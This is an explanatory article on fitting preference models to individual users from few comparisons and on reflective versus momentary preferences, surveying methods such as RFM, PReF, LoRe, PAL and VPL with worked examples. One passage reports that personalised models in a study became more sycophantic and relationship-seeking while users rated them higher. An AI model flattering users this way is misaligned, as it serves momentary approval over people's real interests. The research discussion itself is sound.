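# Fitting a preference model to one person from a few comparisons, and to what that person prefers on reflection

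## Preference models, individual choices and reflective preferences

A preference model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the answer's score. Developers train it to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. It is also called a reward model because its score serves as the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method of turning a raw language model into an assistant. Most preference models pool many people's choices and score an answer the same way for everyone, whereas a personal model's scores depend on who the answer is for. A personal model is hard to build because one person has patience for only a handful of choices. It is also unclear which preferences the model should learn, since the answer a person picks on sight may not be the one they would stand by after some thought.

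### From comparisons to scores

A preference model is fitted to pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The person doesn't have to explain the choice, which is harder than making it. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* that people often cannot fully articulate why they prefer one answer to another.

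Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how the two are related, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on RLHF, derives it in two steps. Each answer has a positive strength, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as e raised to a score r, which can be any number, then gives

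P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The last expression is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A scores 0.7 more than B, then e^−0.7 is about 0.50, and 1/1.50 is about 0.67, so A wins about two times in three. A gap of 2 gives a probability of 0.88. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction because only the gaps matter, so a single score has no meaning on its own.

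Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation rather than a law of nature. It cannot represent someone who reliably prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The usual training procedure also treats each comparison as independent of the last, but Lambert notes in *The Nature of Preferences* that people's preferences can shift as they label examples.

Training lowers the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. With a gap of 0.7 in favour of A, the loss is 0.40 if the person picks A and 1.10 if the person picks B. A model with no information about the person, which gives each option 50 per cent, has a loss of 0.69. Each comparison also pushes the gap towards the observed choice, in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the other answer. Here that probability is 0.33 if the person picks A and 0.67 if the person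 picks B, so the less expected choice changes the model more.

The model that produces the scores is usually a language model. Engineers take one already trained on a large body of text and add a layer that outputs one number at the end of the answer. They typically train it on each comparison only once, since further passes tend to make the model fit quirks of those comparisons.

### Using the scores to steer a language model

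A preference model scores answers but doesn't write them. The simplest way to use one is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers to the same prompt and the system shows the one with the highest score. Barreto and colleagues did this with up to 40 candidates per prompt. In rejection sampling, engineers select answers in the same way but train the language model on the highest-scoring ones, so that it learns to write such answers on its own.

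Reinforcement learning changes the language model more directly. Training maximises E[r] − β·KL, the average score of the model's answers minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities for answers have moved from the old ones, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is there because the score is only a proxy for what people want, and without it, training can lead the model to give answers far from anything the comparisons covered.

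Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate preference model. It keeps the log loss above but replaces the score of an answer with β times the logarithm of a ratio, the answer's probability under the new language model divided by its probability under the old one. Training raises this ratio for chosen answers and lowers it for rejected ones. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on personalised language models with 530 people, used two versions of DPO, one for everybody and one with a learned code for each user.

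Steering outputs by a preference model's scores exaggerates the preferences those scores represent. Suppose someone picks the longer of two answers two times in three, and a preference model captures this with a score gap of 0.7. If the candidates differ only in length, best-of-n selection will show the longer answer every time. Because selection turns a mild tendency into a fixed rule, getting the tendency's direction wrong does much more harm than getting its size wrong.

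### What pooling loses

For any pair of answers, a pooled model is meant to estimate the average, across the population, of each person's probability of choosing the first. Barreto and colleagues illustrate the problem with averaging using a subjective question on which 51 per cent of people prefer answer A and 49 per cent prefer B. A system that always gives A never gives 49 per cent of people the answer they prefer, while one that gives A and B in proportion to their support gives everyone the answer they don't prefer about half the time.

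The problem is also not visible in the score. A population divided 51 to 49 produces a gap of about 0.04, and so does one in which every person is almost indifferent. No amount of pooled data will distinguish the two cases, even though which answer people get matters to everyone in the divided population and hardly matters in the indifferent one.

If the system learns who is asking before it chooses, the share of satisfied people in the example rises from 51 per cent to 100 per cent, provided that each person's preference is firm. But real people do not always give the same answer. If half the population picks A 60 per cent of the time and the other half 40 per cent, the best pooled policy matches a person's choice half the time and the best personal policy only 60 per cent of the time. The case for personal models therefore depends on how much people really disagree. Where they agree, a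 personal model gains nothing, and Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on the error which implies that a model able to tell users apart may then need more data for the same accuracy.

Some evidence on this comes from PRISM, a public dataset in which about 1,500 people described what they want from AI and then rated answers from language models. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, coded the descriptions by the values they mention. Truthfulness came up in 49 per cent of them, and most other values in fewer than a quarter. These figures overstate the conflict, since a person who does not mention creativity may still like it. They are also rough, since the two human coders agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The stronger evidence is that some people asked for a human-like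 manner and others rejected it, and that people also disagreed over whether to have guardrails on what the AI may say. Those who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views.

Disagreement of this kind makes personal models worth trying, but they may not do much better than a model trained on everyone's preferences together. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues found only marginal gains from adapting to each individual.

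### Why ten answers cannot train a model from scratch

Ordinary preference-model training takes at least thousands of comparisons, so it is poorly suited to fitting a personal model from one person's few comparisons. Ten binary answers can come out in only 2^10 = 1,024 ways, so no method can use them to sort people into more than 1,024 types.

The difficulty remains even if most of the model is already in place. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts from an existing preference model that summarises each prompt and answer as a list of 4,096 numbers. The smallest possible personal model on top of it would give each number a weight and add up the results, which leaves 4,096 unknowns to fit from ten comparisons. Unless the ten pairs happen to overlap in an unlucky way, endless settings of the weights reproduce all ten choices but disagree about the eleventh. The log loss does not help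 to choose among them, because multiplying all the weights by a large number drives the loss on the ten answers towards zero. Training without a limit on the weights therefore ends with a model that makes very confident predictions about every pair, few of them well supported. Data from real people can be thinner still. When Bose and colleagues split the PRISM dataset into comparisons for fitting and comparisons for testing, they had on average fewer than four per new person for fitting.

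Experiments support this. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model for each user as a baseline, and it did poorly. Their method, which shares most of what it learns across users, reached the same performance with about 25 times less data. They used language models to simulate users or to fill in missing judgements, and people may be less consistent, so the factor of 25 is a rough guide. Barreto and colleagues found a similar pattern with simulated users who gave ten answers each. Networks with several adjustable layers predicted badly, probably because ten examples were too few to determine so many parameters. A model that learned only a short list of weights per person was right about 70 per cent of the time.

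Adaptation therefore starts from a model that has already learned most of what it needs. It learned to process language from general text, and it learned which differences between answers people care about from other people's comparisons. Some methods store these differences as reward features, a small set of learned scores shared by all users. The new person's ten comparisons are needed only to estimate where that person stands on those differences. The result therefore depends on the earlier raters. If none of them cared about some quality of an answer, ten comparisons from someone who does will not be enough for the model to learn it.

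### Three things a personal model could learn

A hypothetical reader asks an assistant everyday questions. For each question, she sees two equally accurate answers, one of about 300 words and a more direct one of about 80. At first sight, she picks the long one two times in three, perhaps because it looks thorough. When asked what matters to her in general, she says accuracy. A week later, looking at the same pairs and clearly remembering how many long answers she never finished, she prefers the short one two times in three.

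A person's momentary choice is the answer she picks on sight, and almost all preference data consist of such choices. A stated priority is what she says about answers in general. A reflective preference is one she endorses after considering reasons, information and her own inconsistencies. Its definition must also specify a procedure for reflection, because a week's delay, a list of arguments and a talk with a friend could each lead her to a different preference.

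A Bradley-Terry model would have a different target for each of these three. In her momentary choices, the long answer scores 0.7 higher than the short one. Under her stated priority they score the same, since both are accurate. In her reflective preference, the long answer scores 0.7 lower. A model fitted perfectly to her momentary choices would have an average log loss of about 0.87 on the choices she would make on reflection, which is worse than the 0.69 from predicting 50% for each answer. More comparisons of the same kind would not help, because they would only measure the 0.7 in her momentary choices more precisely.

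The distinction is older than language models. Lambert traces part of it to the economist Amartya Sen, who separated what a person chooses from what that person prefers, and part to Albert Hirschman, who observed that people have preferences about their own preferences, such as the reader's wish to be less impressed by length.

PRISM-X gives a practical reason to take it seriously. The fine-tuned models became wordier, more sycophantic (more likely to agree with and flatter the user) and more likely to seek a relationship with the user, and participants rated them higher for these traits. Kirk and colleagues warn that the same traits may do harm over time. That harm is still a conjecture because the study took participants 52 minutes on average, and ratings given in so short a time could hardly have reflected it.

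Asking people for their priorities does not reliably reveal what they would endorse on reflection. The descriptions that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied average 40 words and come from a survey of about 20 questions that took a median of 13 minutes. They treat these descriptions as "top of mind" preferences, influenced by whatever people had recently heard about AI. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, note that psychologists have found that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. If that also holds for considered answers, the reader's second verdict depends partly on how someone asked for it.

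### The PRISM dataset

Much of the evidence on real people comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected the data between 22 November and 22 December 2023 from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries. These included samples of 300 people each from the United Kingdom and the United States, meant to match each country's census. The full sample still leans towards white, Western and educated people.

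Participants began with the survey, where they wrote their descriptions and rated how important various attributes of an AI's answers were to them, from 0 to 100. Average ratings for factuality, fluency and helpfulness were between 86 and 90, so high that they do little to distinguish one person from another. Ratings varied much more for whether an AI should reflect the user's own values, with a mean of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

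Each participant then held about six conversations, two on any topic, two on something related to their values and two on a controversial subject. They wrote the opening prompt and saw up to four answers from a pool of 21 language models. They rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the model they had rated highest, and at the end they said how much each attribute had mattered to their choice. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers. Researchers can get pairwise comparisons by ranking the ratings within a conversation.

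PRISM is valuable here because it links each person's stated priorities to their momentary ratings. It has no judgements that people revisited after weighing reasons. Because participants wrote their own prompts, they almost never judged the same pair of responses, which makes it hard to separate differences in taste from differences in subject. Shenfeld and colleagues needed several judgements of each pair and used language models to generate them, so their results on PRISM are only partly about its participants.

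PRISM can show little about a choice between 80 words and 300, such as the invented reader faces, because Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep to 50 words or fewer. They did this so that length would not sway the ratings and participants would not tire. The models did not always comply, but the opening answers that Chen and colleagues analysed still had a median of only 57 words.

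## Fitting one person's weights on features learned from many people

A common way to adapt a preference model to one person is to describe each answer by a short list of reward features, φ, and fit only the user weights, w, which set how much each feature counts for that person. Three groups proposed this model at about the same time in 2025. Barreto and colleagues call it a reward-feature model (RFM), Shenfeld and colleagues call their version PReF, and Bose and colleagues call theirs LoRe.

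### The two stages

A person's score for answer y to prompt x is a weighted sum of d features:

r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + … + w_dφ_d(x, y)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that this person prefers A to B is then

P(A ≻ B) = σ(w·(φ(A) − φ(B)))

where σ is the logistic function. The features can be complicated functions of the text, since a neural network computes them, but the weights enter only through a sum.

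The first stage uses comparisons from many people, and each comparison is labeled with its rater, who can be identified by an anonymous number. Training adjusts every rater's weights together with the network that computes φ to lower the log loss over all the comparisons. If some raters tend to pick long answers whatever the topic, the loss falls when one of the features tracks length and those raters have a positive weight on it, so training pushes φ to include such a feature.

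In the second stage, engineers freeze φ and fit a new w to the new person's comparisons. Each comparison is now a known list of d differences with a known outcome, so fitting w is an ordinary logistic regression. With a penalty on large weights, this regression has a single best solution, which any standard solver will find. The first stage can instead produce many different solutions, some of them poor, because it multiplies two sets of unknowns.

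The fitted weights can also steer a language model directly. Several existing methods generate text under a weighted sum of rewards whose weights are set at inference time, so a new person's w can be used without retraining. The preference model also isn't limited to pairs. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) states it for a choice among any number of answers, and with two answers it reduces to the formula above.

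### A fit to three comparisons

Suppose φ has two features, length and directness, scaled so that the invented reader's usual two answers, of 300 and 80 words, differ by one unit on each. She makes three comparisons. In the first, she picks the longer of two equally direct answers. In the second, she picks an answer that is longer but less direct. In the third, she picks the more direct of two equally long answers. Subtracting the rejected answer's features from the chosen answer's gives (1, 0), (1, −1) and (0, 1).

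With no penalty, the weights would grow without limit, because any positive weights on length and directness reproduce all three choices as long as the length weight is larger. The fit would imply with increasing certainty that she likes directness, although she chose the more direct answer once and the less direct answer once.

A prior prevents this. The standard normal prior treats each weight, before any data, as a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Fitting then maximises

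Σ log σ(w·δᵢ) − ½(w₁² + w₂²)

where δᵢ is the difference for comparison i. The second term pulls the weights towards zero.

One step of Newton's method from w = 0 nearly solves this. The method approximates the objective by a curved surface at the current guess and jumps to its peak, which requires the slope and the curvature. At zero weights the model gives every choice a probability of one half, so each comparison pushes the weights by half its difference. The total slope is ½[(1, 0) + (1, −1) + (0, 1)] = (1, 0). The prior contributes a curvature of 1 for each weight. Each comparison adds ½ × ½ = 0.25 times the products of its differences, and the result is a matrix with 1.5 on the diagonal and −0.25 off it. Its inverse has 0.686 on the diagonal and 0.114 off it. Multiplying the inverse by the slope gives

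w ≈ (0.69, 0.11)

A second step would change both weights by less than 0.01. The diagonal of the inverse also approximates each weight's remaining variance, so each weight has a standard deviation of about √0.686 = 0.83.

The weight on length has about an 80 per cent chance of being positive. The weight on directness is estimated at 0.11 with a standard deviation of 0.83, so its chance of being positive is only 55 per cent, up from 50 per cent before she answered anything. Her second and third choices pushed it in opposite directions by the same amount. It ends slightly above zero only because length already explains part of the second choice, which therefore counts less against directness. If she had picked the other answer in the third comparison, the weights would have been (0.57, −0.57).

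In her usual pair, the long answer is the less direct one, so the difference is (1, −1) and the estimated gap is 0.69 − 0.11, or about 0.57. This is close to the 0.7 in her momentary choices, but the estimate has a standard deviation of 1.07. That leaves about a 30 per cent chance that she prefers the short answer. If she does, a system that always showed her the higher-scoring answer would be wrong most of the time.

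### Shrinkage towards the average person

A prior centred on zero pulls a new user's predicted preferences towards indifference. Before the user has made any comparisons, all the weights are zero and every response scores the same, which is worse than using a pooled model. Shrinking towards the population's average weights is usually better.

*Personalize at Test Time* (2026), a paper on personalised image generation, writes each user's weights as G + b, where G is shared by all users and captures what people like on average, and b is the user's own deviation from G, with a standard normal prior. Training estimates G and all the deviations together. The paper recommends the method especially for users with only a few pairs, who benefit most from the shared part.

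Suppose the population's average weights are 0 for length and 1 for directness, meaning that people are typically neutral about length and like directness. Fitting the reader's three comparisons with a prior centred on these weights gives about 0.8 for both. The fitted model puts the probability that she likes directness at about 83 per cent, compared with 84 per cent from the prior alone, before she answered. The model's confidence about her taste for directness therefore comes from information about other people, although it looks like something learned from her.

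This estimate is right if she resembles the people behind the average, and it will usually predict better than the first fit. But a builder should therefore look at how far a person's answers have moved a weight, as well as at the weight itself. When there are more features than answers, the prior also sets the part of the fit that the answers can't determine. If none of a person's comparisons varies along some direction in the feature space, the fitted weights in that direction stay exactly at their prior value.

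The strength of the prior's pull depends on how the features are scaled. If φ measured length in tens of thousands of words, an ordinary taste for long answers would need a very large weight, and the penalty would suppress it. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) also splits the weights into a shared part and a personal one, but it penalises the size of the scoring direction that the weights produce, which stays the same when individual features are rescaled.

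### Learning the features

The joint training in the first stage is sensitive to its starting values, so Shenfeld and colleagues compute them from a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of answers. Each entry is 1 or 0, depending on which answer the person chose. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of approximating a large table by a few underlying patterns, gives initial features and weights, which training on the log loss then refines. Results varied much more between runs when training started from random values, especially for new users. The drawback of using the table is that many people must judge the same pairs, which is why PRISM needed the simulated judgements.

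Barreto and colleagues start from a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that has d outputs, and train the whole network. Bose and colleagues leave an existing preference model frozen and learn only a linear map from the 4,096 numbers it produces to a few features. This takes much less computation, but it can use only the information that those numbers contain. In a similar set-up, Eldagla and colleagues found that the random starting point alone moved accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while neighbouring settings of the penalties differed by about a tenth of a point. Every setting therefore has to start from the same values, or tuning will favour the settings that had lucky starts.

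More features can represent more kinds of taste, but each adds a weight to estimate. With 40 answers per user on the augmented PRISM data, Shenfeld and colleagues found little gain beyond six features. In their training table, too, the patterns after about the sixth explained little. Barreto and colleagues simulated users who cared about 13 properties of the text, and their model stayed accurate across more and less varied populations only when it learned at least 32 features. The right number depends on how many ways people differ and how many answers each will give, so it has to be chosen by testing on held-out people.

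The learned features need not correspond to anything a person would recognise. For example, the model could replace length and directness with length plus directness and length minus directness. The reader's weights would change from (0.69, 0.11) to (0.40, 0.29), and every score would stay the same. The same holds for any invertible mixing of the features, so the comparisons fit every version equally well. A penalty on the weights rules out extreme versions but still allows rotations of the features.

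Researchers can still try to name the learned features. Shenfeld and colleagues gave GPT-4 the highest- and lowest-scoring answers along each main direction, and it produced labels such as "Informal vs. Formal" that resembled the traits they had built into the data. But the same label can correspond to different directions, depending on which model wrote the texts used to compute them. Eldagla and colleagues had two language models write contrasting texts for the same six concepts and computed a direction for each concept from each model's texts. For repetition, the two directions had a cosine of −0.25, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 would mean perpendicular. A builder who tells a user "you weight clarity at 0.4" is therefore claiming more than the fit supports.

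### Why more raters help more than more answers

Barreto and colleagues prove how far a model's loss on the training data can be from its loss on the whole population. Let m be the number of raters and n the number of comparisons from each, with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For any given model, with probability at least 1 − δ, the two losses differ by at most

(1/3m) · [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within/n + V_between))], where g = ln(2/δ)

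V_within measures how much the loss varies from one comparison to another for the same person, averaged over people. V_between measures how much the average loss varies from person to person. Collecting more answers per rater reduces only the contribution of V_within, because n divides V_within but not V_between. If a model predicts some people well and others badly, a thousand answers from each of 100 people will show how well it does on those 100, but not how common each kind of person is in the wider population.

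Suppose, for illustration, that V_within = 0.04, V_between = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. With 100 raters and ten answers each, the bound is 0.047. Unlimited answers from the same 100 raters would lower it only to 0.042, while ten answers each from 1,000 raters would lower it to 0.011. In the experiments, accuracy on new users also rose with the number of training raters.

For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when a rater is drawn anew for every comparison. This isn't necessarily the best way to collect data, because the bound limits how far the training loss can be from the true loss, not how low either can go. With only one comparison from each rater, the data contain no evidence that the same person likes both long answers and blunt ones, and a model can explain each rater's choice with weights specific to that rater. Learning features that distinguish people requires at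 least a few comparisons from each. A second result extends the bound to the model that training selects, but the bound becomes looser by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different models training could have selected.

In *PAL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) also prove that the extra error for a new user is at most about √((D² + DK²)/N) + √(K/m′), leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Each answer being compared is described by D numbers, N is the number of people in the training data, K is the number of weights per person and m′ is the number of responses from the new user. More responses from the new user reduce the second term, and they need to determine only K weights. They don't reduce the first term, which reflects errors in what the model learned from other people. The proof assumes a linear map and compared answers drawn at random from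 a sphere, so the bound is a guide to the trade-off but doesn't give a usable sample size.

### LoRe, PAL and Decomposed Reward Models

LoRe requires each user's weights to be non-negative and to add up to 1 (that is, to lie on a simplex). This keeps the weights from growing without limit when there are few answers, even without a prior. However, without negative weights, a single feature can't represent both a person who likes length and one who dislikes it. Eldagla and colleagues showed this with simulated users who had opposite tastes. With one feature, LoRe predicted at chance (51 per cent), while weights that could take either sign reached 89 per cent. LoRe also reached 89 per cent when it had two features, one of which could stand for the opposite of the other.

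The simplex also constrains only the user weights, so the features can still overfit. LoRe's features did so on Community Alignment, a dataset of comparisons from about 15,000 people in five countries. LoRe fitted over 99 per cent of its training choices but predicted only 61 per cent of new ones, worse than the preference model it was built on.

PAL scores an answer by how close it lies to the person's ideal point in a learned space. Each ideal point is a mixture of K prototypes shared by everyone, again with non-negative weights that add up to 1. An ideal point can represent a taste for a moderate amount of something. If length is a coordinate, a person can prefer 150 words to both 80 and 300, whereas a single weight on length always favours one extreme. The model is still close to a weighted sum, because the squared distance expands into a term shared by all users, a term linear in the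 person's ideal point, and a constant that cancels when two answers are compared. A weighted sum with flexible enough features could also learn "close to 150 words" as a feature. A second version, PAL-B, lets the person's ideal point depend on the prompt.

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Decomposed Reward Models, which can learn features from large preference datasets that don't record who made each comparison. For each pair, the method subtracts the list of numbers representing the rejected answer from the list representing the chosen one. Principal component analysis then finds the directions along which these differences vary most, and each direction becomes a feature. However, these directions are not necessarily the ones on which people disagree.

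For a new user, the method weights each feature by e raised to minus its average loss on the user's examples, then rescales the weights to add up to 1, rather than fitting them jointly. A feature with an average loss of 0.40 gets about twice the weight of one with a loss of 1.10. Since no weight can be negative, each direction may have to appear twice, once with each sign. Gains levelled off at about 100 features. With only three examples, results were unstable, and using fewer features sometimes worked better.

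### Results, and who the users were

The main results below are all for people or simulated users who were not in the training data. Accuracy is the share of held-out choices predicted correctly, and win rate is the share of prompts on which the personalised answer beat the baseline's.

| Method | Users and dataset | Answers per new user | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | 500 simulated, UltraFeedback | 10 | about 70% accuracy | lower, for a pooled model |
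| PReF | simulated, Attributes | 10 | 83% win rate | the initial model's answers |
| PReF | 28 real volunteers | 15 | 67% win rate | GPT-4o's default answers |
| LoRe | 1,000 simulated, PersonalLLM | 9 | 93.3% accuracy | 86.4%, pooled model |
| LoRe | 20 real annotators, Reddit summaries | 50 | 66.7% accuracy | 64.3%, pooled model |
| LoRe | 643 real participants, PRISM | about 4 | 71.0% accuracy (now in doubt) | 61.0%, pooled model |
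| PAL | simulated tastes, Reddit summaries | 10 | 91.6% accuracy | 55.4%, pooled DPO |
| Decomposed Reward Models | five attributes in place of users, RPR | 5 | 90.0% accuracy | 71.4%, single-score model |

The largest gains come from simulated users, whose preferences often had the form that the method assumes. In the RFM experiment, each user liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties, such as the number of adverbs, and always chose the answer with the higher total. The PersonalLLM users were mixtures of ten existing preference models, with non-negative weights adding up to 1, which is the same form that LoRe assumes. They compared only the answers they scored highest and lowest, so none of the comparisons were close. For PAL, the preference labels depended on the length of the summary. Most users favoured longer summaries and the rest favoured shorter ones. The model had two prototypes,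 so a user's ten answers only had to show which group the user belonged to.

These experiments still show what a method can recover when the structure is there. In the RFM experiment, Barreto and colleagues also fitted user weights on features from a pooled model, which had learned them without knowing who made each choice. This did no better than the pooled model without any adaptation. So, at least for tastes of this kind, the features must be learned from data that identifies who made each choice. Barreto and colleagues also gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same ten examples in the prompt, and both predicted at chance. Those models date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about what newer ones could do.

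As a step towards real preferences, one RFM experiment used existing preference models, each trained on many people's choices, in place of users. With 50 examples from the held-out model, RFM matched or beat the pooled baseline in most cases. However, the experiment used only examples on which at least three of these models disagreed with the majority, which favours a method designed for disagreement.

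In Decomposed Reward Models, each "user" is a set of comparisons about one quality, such as humour or scientific rigour. With features from one small model, using five examples to weight the principal components raised accuracy from 71 to 90 per cent. Weighting 100 random directions in the same way reached 85 per cent, so most of the gain came from having many directions to choose among, and the principal components added a smaller amount.

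PReF's test on real volunteers is the most direct evidence that a handful of choices can be enough to produce text people prefer. Each volunteer compared answers to 30 prompts, without knowing that the first 15 choices were used to fit their weights and the last 15 to test them. PReF picked its questions to be informative. The personalised answers beat GPT-4o's defaults, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 57 to 77 per cent for the win rate. But the test can't show how much of this gain came from fitting weights to each person. If most volunteers preferred, say, shorter answers than GPT-4o's, their weights would all have shifted the same way, and one setting for everybody might have done nearly as well.

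The strongest published result on PRISM, LoRe's 71 per cent accuracy, is no longer reliable. Eldagla and colleagues found that the code released with LoRe stored the chosen answer as plain text but the rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks around it, so a model could identify the rejected answer by its punctuation. After they fixed this, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98 per cent to about 59, no better than the preference model it started from. They report that the LoRe team, in private correspondence, attributed the higher published accuracies to the fault. Because the published figure was 71 per cent, not 98, it is unclear how much the fault raised it, but it can no longer count as evidence that four answers are enough. The other two LoRe results also need to be rerun.

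Personal weights showed no benefit in their own method either. On Community Alignment, they fitted 200 people with a median of 225 comparisons per person. Setting everyone's personal part to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For 60 new people, personal weights fitted to five answers gave predictions about 1.2 points worse than the population's weights alone. With more answers, the difference disappeared, but personal weights still gave no gain. The shared part did improve accuracy, by about 3 points over the original preference model on people outside the fitting data.

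They checked that the method could detect personal tastes by planting two groups with opposite preferences in PRISM's data. Personal weights reached 88 per cent accuracy, while a single shared direction reached 57 per cent. This rules out a simple failure of the fitting procedure for strong, clean tastes, but it could still have missed weaker or more complicated ones. The features were also linear in the output of a frozen preference model trained on pooled choices. If that model had already discarded what distinguishes people, as the baseline in the RFM experiment suggests can happen, no weights fitted to its output could recover it.

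### When a weighted sum fails

A weighted sum can only represent tastes that its features cover. Suppose the reader also cares whether an answer cites its sources, but φ contains only length and directness. If two answers are equally long and direct but only one has citations, the difference in features is (0, 0). The model then gives each answer a probability of one half of being picked, whatever her weights are, even if she always picks the one with citations.

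The problem is worse when the missing quality tends to occur with one the model has. If cited answers tend to be longer, her choices will look like a taste for length, and the model will recommend long answers even when they have no citations. The solution is to add the missing feature, either by training on raters who care about it or by hand. Barreto and colleagues point out that a builder can append handcrafted features to the learned ones, for qualities such as factuality.

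PAL has a tighter limit, because a person's ideal point must lie between the prototypes. If the most concise prototype corresponds to 80-word answers, the model will estimate that someone who wants 30 words wants 80. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding prototypes as new users arrive. A model whose weights can be positive or negative could extend the same feature further, but might extrapolate beyond anything the raters wanted.

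The method also assumes that one set of weights applies to every request. The reader may want long answers about a medical diagnosis and short ones about train times. If her weight on length is +1 for half of her questions and −1 for the other half, she picks the longer of two otherwise equal answers 73 per cent of the time on the first kind and 27 per cent on the second. A single weight fitted to both kinds comes out near zero, so the model predicts her choices about as well as chance. Someone who knew when she preferred longer answers would be right 73 per cent of the time.

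Since φ depends on the prompt as well as the answer, a model can in principle learn separate features for length in medical answers and length in practical ones. PAL-B builds in a dependence on the prompt through its shared prototypes. Both approaches can learn only variation that the training raters showed. If the model learns a separate length feature for each of five kinds of request, five weights must be fitted for a new user instead of one, and ten comparisons provide about two per weight.

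## Adapting by inferred user codes, meta-learning, soft prompts or written profiles

With linear weights, the system fits a small regression for each new person, which can only reweight the shared features. Other methods train a network to infer a person's preferences from their comparisons, or train a model's starting parameters so that it needs only brief fitting to each person. Some describe the person in ordinary words, which the person could read and dispute.

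### Variational preference learning

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) represents a person by a user code, z, which is a short list of numbers with no meanings assigned in advance. The method, VPL, trains two networks together, an encoder and a reward model. The encoder takes some of a person's comparisons and outputs a mean and a variance for each number in z. The reward model then scores an answer using a code drawn from the distribution those means and variances define.

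During training, the encoder sees a few of one rater's comparisons, and the reward model has to predict another choice by the same rater. Training maximises

E[log P(choice | z)] − KL(q(z | comparisons) ‖ p(z))

where q is the encoder's distribution over codes and p is a prior that is the same for everyone. The first term favours codes that predict choices. The second charges the encoder for moving away from the prior, which discourages it from giving every rater a very precise code on thin evidence. Poddar and colleagues also paired each training comparison with four or eight different samples of the rater's other comparisons, and found this essential with many users.

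A new person answers two to eight questions, and the encoder produces their code in one pass, with no fitting. The system stores the means and variances. Because the code enters a neural network along with the prompt and answer, one code can represent "long answers about medicine, short ones about trains", as long as some training raters had that pattern.

The size of the scores can vary widely from one code to another, since comparisons only show the differences between scores. In reinforcement learning, the same penalty β would therefore restrain the model much more for a person with small scores than for a person with large ones. To avoid this, Poddar and colleagues replace an answer's score with its average probability of beating other answers, which always lies between 0 and 1.

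The language tests of VPL used only constructed users. With two users, one who cared only about helpfulness and one who cared only about honesty, VPL built on GPT-2 predicted 75 per cent of choices correctly and a pooled model 50 per cent. With four such users, the figures were 61 and 53 per cent. The test mostly left out pairs on which the users agreed, so a pooled model had little chance of doing well. VPL still beat the pooled model when a quarter of the answers shown to the encoder were flipped at random.

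Real preferences are weaker, and the code can carry no information, a failure called posterior collapse. Suppose half of all people pick the longer answer two times in three and the other half one time in three. Knowing a person's group lowers the average log loss from 0.69 to 0.64 per comparison. A code that fully identifies the group adds 0.69 to the KL term. If the training loss includes this term once per person at full weight, the code must help predict more than twelve comparisons to lower the total loss. With fewer comparisons, giving everyone the same code produces a lower loss, which turns VPL into a pooled model.

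*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar model in which the code affects the score more when the person's comparisons give a clearer signal.

### Variational Reward Factorization

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) combines VPL's encoder with a weighted sum of reward features. The method, VRF, learns a set of shared preference styles in advance. Each style has its own reward feature and bell curve in the space of user codes.

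For a new person, the encoder turns each comparison into a separate bell curve and averages the means, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. Suppose one dimension of the code is the taste for length, and the encoder assigns these values to the invented reader's three comparisons. Her choice of the longer of two equally direct answers has mean 1 and variance 1. Her choice of a longer but less direct answer has mean 1 and variance 2, because directness may also have affected the choice. Her choice between equally long answers has mean 0 and variance 4. The weights are therefore 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so her code has mean (1 + 0.5 + 0)/1.75 = 0.86 and variance 1/1.75 = 0.57.

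This variance shrinks with every comparison, whether or not the comparisons agree. Two comparisons, each encoded with variance 1, give a combined variance of 0.5 whether both point to +1 or one points to +1 and the other to −1. Lee and colleagues intend the variance to reflect both scarce data and varied taste, but the encoder processes each comparison separately, so a conflict between two of them does not raise the variance.

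The distance from the person's code to each style then determines the weights:

distance² = (1/D)·(‖μ_user − μ_style‖² + ‖σ_user − σ_style‖²), weight ∝ e^(−distance²/τ)

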